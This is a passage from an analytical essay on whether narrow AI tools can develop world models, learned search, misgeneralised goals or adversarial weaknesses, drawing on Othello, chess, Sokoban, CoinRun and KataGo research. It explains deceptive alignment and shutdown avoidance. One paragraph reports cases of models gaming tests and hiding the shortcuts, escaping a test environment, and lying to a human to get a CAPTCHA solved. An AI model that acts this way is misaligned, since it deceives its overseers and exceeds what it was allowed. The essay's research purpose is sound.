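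The post goes too far in claiming that every kind of AI stays within its assigned task by definition. Developers decide what a neural network receives and what it can output, but they do not decide what it represents internally. If it outputs text or computer commands, they cannot list in advance everything it might do. A robot might even learn to avoid interruption without any concept of being switched off. If interruptions reduce its reward during training and its camera shows the trainer approaching, it could develop a habit of moving away. An engine whose only input is a chess position could not learn this.

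### Knowledge of the wider world

Omohundro's argument therefore needs a further premise, that the system has a model of the world beyond its task. *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point from the side of those worried about AI. According to the entry, a system will start avoiding shutdown once it understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that it is surrounded by programmers who have their own beliefs, and that the outside world affects its goals. This understanding might come from its programmers, from broad learning, or from becoming very good at improving itself. The entry describes the programs of its time as nowhere near this point, but that is out of date for language models, whose training text discusses AI systems and their programmers at length.

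A mathematical result helps to show when a system must have such a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents in a simple kind of environment, with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. They gave the agent goals made up of as many as *n* subgoals in sequence, and assumed that its chance of success was always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that its choices then reveal the probability *P* of each move between states, with an error of at most

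√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.11 for goals with 51 subgoals and 0.03 for goals with 501. An agent that can reliably pursue goals with many subgoals must therefore contain an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

The proof by Richens and colleagues works by offering an agent a choice between two goals. For example, a robot facing a door that sometimes sticks can aim for the door to open at most 30 times in the next 100 attempts, or more than 30 times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals, and a competent robot picks the more likely one. Raising the number from 30 until the robot changes its choice gives an estimate of how often the door opens. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, this method recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment even from agents that failed completely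 at some goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot observe everything around them. It also shows that the result holds for agents competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

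However, the model in these theorems covers only the environment where the agent is competent. A chess engine's environment is the board and the opponent's moves, so even perfect play requires no information about off switches. An agent that could reliably run an office would need a model of the office, including the people who might replace it. The premise missing from Omohundro's argument therefore becomes more likely to hold as a system becomes more general, but not as it gets better at one closed game. Richens and colleagues also caution that they proved only that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

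Even a system that understands its situation might not resist shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is stronger still, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it.

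Thorstad's reply gives little reason to think Omohundro's robot would be safe, because the robot values nothing except chess. The reply works better for general models, which have learned about many human concerns. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. A system's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent, but this answer shows that the model can represent reasons for holding back. Real chess engines lack the knowledge to behave like Omohundro's robot, and general models may not pursue one goal single-mindedly enough to do so.

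### Search and objectives that emerge in training

Omohundro took the robot's goal as given, but training does not specify how a neural network should achieve good performance. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked whether the network might learn to run its own search, guided by an objective of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either, because the training algorithm searched for good weights and the finished network only applies them. Learned optimisation occurs when the finished network also searches.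 They call such a network a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below", because its search sits below that of the training algorithm.

They expect this mainly when a task presents many different situations. In their simplest model, training has *P* units of optimisation to spend on *N* situations that each need a different response. It can spend them on ready-made responses, which means dividing them among the situations, or on a search routine that contributes *x* units every time the network runs and costs *f*(*x*) to develop. Each situation then gets a total of

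(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

units. If, for illustration, *f*(*x*) = *x*², the total is highest when *x* = *N*/2. With *P* = 1,000 and two situations, the best search routine contributes 1 unit and ready-made responses contribute 499.5. With 20 situations, search contributes 10 units and ready-made responses only 45. The paper describes this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it shows why search is more useful when ready-made answers have to cover more cases.

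Hubinger and colleagues also discuss several other conditions:

| | Makes learned search more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Varied situations with a common structure | Simple rules that cover every case |
| People | Predicting or imitating human decisions | No need for information about people |
| Network | Large, with memory of earlier steps | Small, or no more than a table of answers |
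| Training | A preference for short, simple solutions | A penalty for slow computation |
| Search by programmers | None | Already built in |

Narrow, repetitive tasks mostly belong in the right-hand column. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so training need not produce a system that searches. A network that checks identical bottles for cracks doesn't need a model of human decisions. The paper therefore suggests restricting the tasks on which developers train AI systems, and mentions combining many individual services, much as Drexler proposed.

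But a narrow task can still involve many different situations. Chess has an enormous variety of positions, and Hubinger and colleagues use it, along with Go and the Japanese game shogi, to illustrate why search is useful. In 2019 the best programs for these games used search algorithms written by programmers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network without one might have to learn something similar to play well, and Richens and colleagues cite later evidence of planning inside networks that nobody designed to plan. Even repetitive training could lead a network to learn search. If it trains on one long maze, a general method for solving mazes may take less space to store than the list of turns, so a training process that favours simple solutions could produce a network that can solve any maze.

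A network that searches need not search for what the developers wanted. Using θ for the network's weights and π for its behaviour, the relationship is

θ\* = argmax E[*O*training(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[*O*learned(π | θ)]

Training selects weights by how well the resulting behaviour scores on the training objective, while the network selects its behaviour using a learned objective. Two learned objectives that produce the same behaviour in training therefore get the same score. Suppose a system learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might be searching for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Similarly, a cleaning robot might have learned to collect as much dust as possible. It would clean floors well, but it would also vacuum the soil out of a potted plant if it found one.

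The 2019 paper is theoretical. It states that the machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous optimisers, that the conditions for them were very poorly understood, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. The idea has since entered general teaching material. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that learned optimisation can arise in any flexible model trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, including models that predict the next word. Like the 2019 paper, it finds no guarantee that the two objectives agree beyond the training data.

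The most worrying version is deceptive alignment, in which a system with its own objective understands that it is in training and behaves as its developers want to keep training from changing that objective. This again requires knowledge of the wider world. If a chess network learned to search, it might misjudge positions or pursue something other than checkmate, but it would still search only chess moves. Learned optimisation can therefore make a narrow system's behaviour less predictable without enabling it to deceive anyone.

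### Training without a blueprint

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combine several of these ideas in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, so the systems already do things nobody told them to do. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by putting the expected results directly into its code, and users reported that it hid some of these shortcuts in other files. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that training rewards cheating whenever nobody catches it. They also describe how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and how GPT-4 told a human worker that it had impaired vision to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA.

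They expect more of this as developers train AI systems to be more effective, since longer tasks require more initiative. AI companies also want agents because customers and investors do. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2012. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input, and most software likewise acts without human advice, because getting that advice usually takes too much time or effort, or adds too little.

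These cases are good evidence that developers cannot make a general model behave like a passive tool just by wanting it to. But they all involve general language models. Protein predictors are also grown, in the sense that they come from training, but Yudkowsky and Soares give no example of one taking initiative. Whether narrow systems share the problem depends on what training on a narrow task produces.

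### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that researchers can investigate:

1. **Does training on one task produce only one ability?** If a chess network learns anything useful beyond chess, or learns to plan, the knowledge premise is weaker than it looks.
2. **What do narrow systems do when their inputs or surroundings change?** Defenders expect mostly errors, while the theory of learned optimisation allows for a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal.
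3. **How often do narrow systems use unintended methods or cause side effects?** A system can do this within its assigned task and without any knowledge of people.
4. **What does narrow extra training do to a general model?** It might confine the model to one subject, leave its other abilities intact, or change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.
5. **Does a general model keep to a single assigned job?** The answer depends on how it handles out-of-domain queries, including those from users who are trying to get round its instructions.
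6. **Can developers build very capable systems that stay narrow?** Some valuable tasks may require the same broad knowledge that makes a system hard to control.
7. **Do competition and law keep tools narrow?** Even if narrow systems are safer, companies may earn more by making them general or letting them act.

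## Whether training on one task yields only one ability

Researchers have looked inside networks that learned a single game and found structures that nobody designed, including a record of the board and plans for future moves. These findings support the claim that a narrow system can build rich internal machinery. They don't show that such a system can do anything outside its task, since the machinery a network develops for chess could be useless elsewhere.

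Most of the evidence comes from two techniques, probing and intervention. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a particular fact from those activations, such as the colour of the disc on a square. If the probe succeeds, the fact is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. So researchers also intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match.

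### An Othello network's record of the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, flipping any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. They didn't give it the rules or the board, and they represented the squares as arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn even that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because a second network did almost as well (0.02%) after training on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves.

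Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on an untrained copy of the network, so the trained network supplied most of the information.

The researchers intervened by adjusting the network's activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Predictions made before the intervention had 2.68 errors on average, and those made after it had 0.12. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in training.

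Later work simplified and generalized the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network records discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and that simple vector arithmetic can change this record. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found the board layout in seven language models they trained on Othello moves.

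Researchers often call such a record a "world model". *MetaOthello* (2026) explains that the term here means information from which somebody could reconstruct the current state of the game, not a simulator that predicts the result of each action. The Othello results show that a network can track the current state of a game, but planning also requires information about future states.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

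The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program that people wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network chooses each move in a single pass and still reaches a Lichess rating above 2,600. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one does not, because easy positions may not require look-ahead. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

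The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could measure how much each square contributes to the decision. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run, and recorded how far the probability of the correct first move fell. In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, the square where the player's *second* move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect of 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

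One component appears to carry this information back to the choice of the first move. Jenner and colleagues set one of its numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They also built a probe that predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

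These figures apply to difficult puzzles with one clear solution, so they reveal little about how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, as a system would in the theory of learned optimisation. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), other habits from training can override the look-ahead, so finding the mechanism is not enough to predict which move the network will play.

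Leela's training may also have encouraged look-ahead more than most training would. The network learned to imitate the results of an earlier version that used search, so approximating search would have improved its score.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning, without giving them examples of search to imitate, a simulator of the game, or a planning routine.

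In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the readings usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the original route would not have worked. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for a few steps at the start.

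To check that the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's vectors to the activations to steer the network toward the long route. This worked in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, when the choice concerned the player's path, and in 56–81% when it concerned a box's path. Random vectors of similar size worked in only 4–34%.

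Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder, standard levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but interventions changed a box's direction as intended in only 49.3% of cases. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Interventions often failed when the change would have left a box stuck, and the network usually formed a better plan once the researchers stopped intervening.

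The network also apparently learned to delay so that it could compute for longer, although nobody had programmed it to. The player sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. The network's plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 at other times. Making the player wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

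Bush and colleagues think the planning strongly resembles a search from both ends, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scores rival plans and picks the best, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partially reconstructs the mechanism and supports parts of both views. It shows plans spreading from boxes and targets, using a learned rule for how each push changes a box's position. The evidence therefore seems strong for learned planning but is still incomplete for full learned optimisation.

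### What single-task networks can do outside their task

All of these tests used the game that the network had learned. In Sokoban, the success furthest from the training data was on larger levels. Taufeeque and colleagues first had to replace the network's output module, which accepted only boards of the original size. The modified network then solved 64 of 484 levels that exceeded 10 squares in both dimensions. It did generalize beyond its training distribution, as the chess transformer did when it played Chess960.

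A chess network's design makes it hard to test for other abilities. Leela receives the position as a set of yes-or-no maps, such as one that marks every square with a white pawn, and returns a score for each possible move, so nobody can ask it an arithmetic question. Its look-ahead might contain something useful for other problems, but to find out, researchers would have to attach new inputs and outputs and retrain it, and it would no longer be the original chess engine. The look-ahead does make the network's moves harder to explain from its code, but it concerns only chess, so the knowledge premise still holds.

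Text removes the obstacle of incompatible inputs. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, trained language models from random starting weights on either 3.2 million mathematics questions with worked answers or 2.6 million programming questions. They also gave the same training to models that had already been through general pre-training, then tested every model on both subjects. For their largest models, with 14 billion weights, the average accuracy was:

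| Training | School mathematics (MATH-500) | Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench V5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| Programming only | 0.0% | 51.0% |
| General pre-training, then mathematics | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| General pre-training, then programming | 0.1% | 60.3% |

The networks without pre-training scored 0.0% on the other subject at all four sizes tested. This was a favourable case for transfer, because mathematics and programming are closely related and both sets of answers contained long chains of reasoning in English. The network trained on mathematics did learn to write coherent English, but its training examples were full of English.

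The zeros probably overstate how separate the abilities are, because the benchmarks expect answers in a particular format. Before the extra training, the pre-trained 14-billion-weight model scored 13.6% on MATH-500 under strict marking and 56.5% when Hassid and colleagues searched the whole reply for an answer. A model that learned to answer everything with a program might still have some mathematical ability that strict marking could not detect. This is more plausible for the pre-trained models, which could already do a lot of mathematics. There is so far no good evidence that networks trained from scratch gain abilities in subjects their training data did not cover.

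### Language models that play games and improve at mathematics

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, training on a narrow task seems to have improved other abilities too. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that handles both images and text, on Snake and on a game that involved judging how far an object had turned between two pictures. The model's average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 50.6%, although the games contained no mathematics problems. It improved much more on geometry, from 44.8% to 57.1%, and on arithmetic and counting in pictures of three-dimensional scenes, from 54.9% to 81.7%.

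The games themselves contributed to the improvement, since training on Snake with random answers marked as correct barely changed the overall average. But the prompts also contained hints written by another general model, such as advice to calculate distances to the nearest apple. Training on Snake alone raised the mathematics average by 1.7 points with these hints and by only 0.3 without them.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used text alone. Their models played three games against copies of themselves: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker) and a negotiation game. The models received a reward only for the result. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%.

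Game training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 from 73.4% to 78.2%, but this doesn't show that a chess engine could learn mathematics from chess. Qwen is a language model that could already solve most of the problems before it played any games, and it reasons in words before each move. In poker, it might write out what happens if it folds and what happens if it calls, and it can work through cases the same way on an equation. When Liu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the late game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions. The chess engine Leela has no written reasoning to carry over and no knowledge of equations to apply it to.

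The pattern of gains also suggests that game training mostly brings out existing abilities. Three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while two models that had already received further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gained 2.0, started from an average of 23.9% and so had plenty of room to improve, though its different pre-training may partly explain the small gain. On six games against a fixed opponent, the base model won 18.7% of its matches, the game-trained model won 59.5%, and an instruction-tuned model that Liu and colleagues used for comparison won 57.6%. Ordinary training in following instructions can apparently account for most of the game-trained model's improvement over the base model.

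Researchers try to distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of old ones by allowing a model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5% to 30%. Given 100 attempts, the base model would already have solved it at least once 99.4% of the time. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared a base model with one trained using Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming tasks. The trained model did better with few attempts and the base model did better with many, although the second difference was not statistically significant. The paper also gives a formal argument that this kind of self-play cannot produce solutions that the base model had no chance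 of producing.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, from May 2026, is less favourable to that view. It criticises an earlier study for mixing mathematics problems into the training, which makes it hard to tell what the puzzles contributed. After pre-training, its own 7-billion-weight model trained only on logic puzzles, and the paper reports better results on hard mathematics even when the model had several attempts. So puzzle training may sometimes do more than make a model reliable. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* still described the extent of such transfer as "actively debated". But that debate is about what games add to a model that already has general pre-training. None of these studies trained a network from scratch on games and found that it could do mathematics.

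### What decides whether ability spreads

Breadth of earlier training seems to matter most. A pre-trained model has already been trained on equations, programs and arguments, so a habit learned in a game can also apply to them. But breadth is not sufficient, since Hassid and colleagues' pre-trained models scored near zero. The method of the later training also matters. When Xie and colleagues trained their model to imitate correct Snake moves instead of rewarding it for finding them, its mathematics average fell from 47.7% to 38.0%.

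The format of the input can block transfer even when the problems are of the same kind. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained a small language model on physics problems written either as code or in ordinary language. When trained on code, the model scored 59.5% on the code version but only 28.0% on the ordinary-language version. When trained on ordinary language, it scored 47.5% on problems in that form and 49.0% on the code version, so transfer was much better in this direction. Training in a format that can express many subjects, unlike a list of chess positions, may help transfer.

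The effect of training on several games is less certain. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, Snake helped more with coordinates, and the rotation game helped more with angles and lengths. Liu and colleagues found that their poker specialist won 91.7% of its matches at an unfamiliar dice game against the other specialists, while the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. Skills therefore transfer most easily to tasks that resemble the training game. Yet adding two more games to Kuhn poker raised the average reasoning score by only 1.1 points. What a model learns from each game may matter more than the number of games. *Stratagem* (2026) contrasts the rule "King usually wins, so bet", which is useful only in poker, with the habit of listing every case and calculating its expected payoff, which applies to almost any decision.

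Protein predictors fit this account. Their known extra abilities, such as predicting how proteins interact, use the same kind of input as the original task and rely on similar patterns. Developers who want to know what else a single-task system can do should probably start by testing it on closely related tasks.

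## What narrow systems do when their inputs or surroundings change

A single-task system can go wrong without abilities beyond its task. After a distribution shift, it may lose its skill, or it may keep its skill but use it for the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than lost skill, because a skilful system pursuing the wrong goal can bring about bad situations that an unskilled one, which can only cause accidents, would never reach. A wrong goal is also harder to spot, as with the shop's assistant that politely refunds fraudulent claims.

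Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour, counting a system as goal-directed if pursuit of some reward explains its behaviour better than a fixed set of reactions does. They tried this test on artificial paths through a 20 × 20 grid. The test gave an efficient path to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as a path to the right square. It gave a probability of 0.07 to a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also doesn't show that a system searches for plans, so goal misgeneralisation can occur without learned optimisation.

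### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The network received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

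The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places and changed nothing else in the game. The network still steered the character skilfully to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. This differs from specification gaming, where the stated objective is wrong, because the reward in CoinRun was exactly what the researchers wanted.

A character that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the success rate alone is misleading. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a network that collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a program that only made random moves to the right collected it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may come only from the network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the character ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand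 wall, with the coin still visible behind it.

As in the example of the mazes with red doors, the training data fitted both goals. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so more levels of the same kind would not have favoured the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training in such an environment can lead to goal misgeneralisation. Which goal the network learns then depends on which one that type of network picks up more easily, and moving right seems to be easier than finding a coin.

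The network might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to move right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The character reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on those estimates. This part and the part that controls movement had trained together on the same levels but learned different substitutes for the coin.

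When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin much more often, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the network to cope with coins anywhere. The original 100,000 levels varied in almost every other way, so variety by itself does not prevent the problem. Developers have to identify the particular feature that coincides with the goal before they can vary it.

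A looser coincidence can have the same effect. In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the character collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In these levels, the network collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed the reward. Occasionally, the character spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

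### Preventing and predicting the wrong goal

How rare can the revealing levels be before training misses them? Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a simple condition. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of the training levels reward the right goal but not the wrong one. A network that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still do perfectly on all the other levels, so it loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible score, the wrong goal can survive whenever

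α ≤ ε

For example, if 1% of levels are revealing and training gets within 0.02 of the best score, the network can fail every revealing level.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the network does worst compared with what was possible. They measure this by regret, the gap between the best achievable score *V* on a level θ and the score of the network's behaviour π:

regret(π, θ) = max *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ), taken over all possible behaviours π′

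A mouse that always runs to the top left corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there has zero regret when the cheese is in that corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. A second program that picks high-regret levels will therefore keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the network's average score is within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels.

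The experimental results were more mixed. In the cheese maze and in a version of Keys and Chests, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were revealing. In a third game, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods worked in the cheese maze when 1% of levels were revealing. The strongest one worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing, but it relied on a separate algorithm that calculated the best possible score for each level. Developers with a harder task would have to estimate that score, and in Keys and Chests one regret-based method with estimated scores did worse than standard training. The approach also assumes that developers can produce revealing situations and reward the right behaviour in them, which is easy for mazes but much harder for a tool that will be used on next year's hospital patients.

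Armstrong and colleagues instead had a person choose the goal. Their algorithm compared images from 50 test levels with the training data and produced two candidate goals, one matching the coin and the other matching the right-hand end of the level. The person chose the coin. After more training, the network collected it in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for a version that pursued both candidates. The approach is useful because the person only has to recognise the right goal. However, the researchers tested it on one game, and several of their claims depend on a proprietary algorithm.

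More recent work tries to predict what a network will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 networks to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve learned one target, and the others learned two targets in succession. The researchers then put each network in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a score *s*, such that

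P(*A* before *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

If *A*'s score is 1 higher than the other object's, the network reaches *A* first about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more popular object in the remaining pairs with 89.7% accuracy. The networks thus behaved fairly consistently in unfamiliar mazes, although training had not required them to.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. They built a small model that predicts a network's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, though so far only in these mazes. Which feature a network prefers still depends heavily on the details of the experiment. In theirs, shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained a network to reach a yellow line, and when they then offered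 it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Because early preferences can persist, a single-task system that is retrained for a new job might carry over its earlier goal. This is one reason to rebuild it from scratch instead.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to poor play

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, that beat the Go program KataGo almost every time. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and it plays far better than any human professional under normal conditions. Like chess, Go should be a favorable example for defenders of narrow systems, because its rules are fixed and programs train against an opponent that plays to win.

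The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the weights. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. KataGo plays better when it is given more "visits", roughly the number of positions its search examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

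The adversary is a bad Go player, and human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading Go programs. The trick takes some skill, but far less than beating these programs by playing well.

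This is a loss of skill, since KataGo still plays to win but misjudges whether its ring is safe. In the *Beyond the Board* discussion on LessWrong, KataGo's developer explained that ring-shaped groups are rare when the program plays against itself, so it has too little data to learn them well. What it learns about ordinary groups does not carry over. There are also a vast number of ring positions, so each attack probably exploits only one or two of many weaknesses.

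### Repairs to the Go programs

Wang and colleagues first trained an adversary that got KataGo to pass too early when it played without search. They added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new adversary trained against the repaired program learned the ring attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three more ambitious repairs. KataGo's developer had already begun starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type.

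Practice positions protected KataGo well against the original adversary, and after the nine rounds it usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But new adversaries defeated all three repairs. The table gives their results. The 27% figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, also called *Beyond the Board*.

| Repaired program | New attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
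| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 91% at 512 visits |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the final adversary of the series | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the "gift" attack, the Go program KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. That rule almost never affects the best move. According to KataGo's developer, the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the rule changes, so the network seems to have learned to ignore the rule.

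The repairs did increase the computation needed for attacks, and more search often helped. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The bottleneck was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for current versions. In July 2026, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, and the deciding game was a calm contest over territory. Shin's win is weak evidence about whether the ring attack still works, because it reflects KataGo's strength in ordinary play, which rarely produces the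 positions that the attack exploits.

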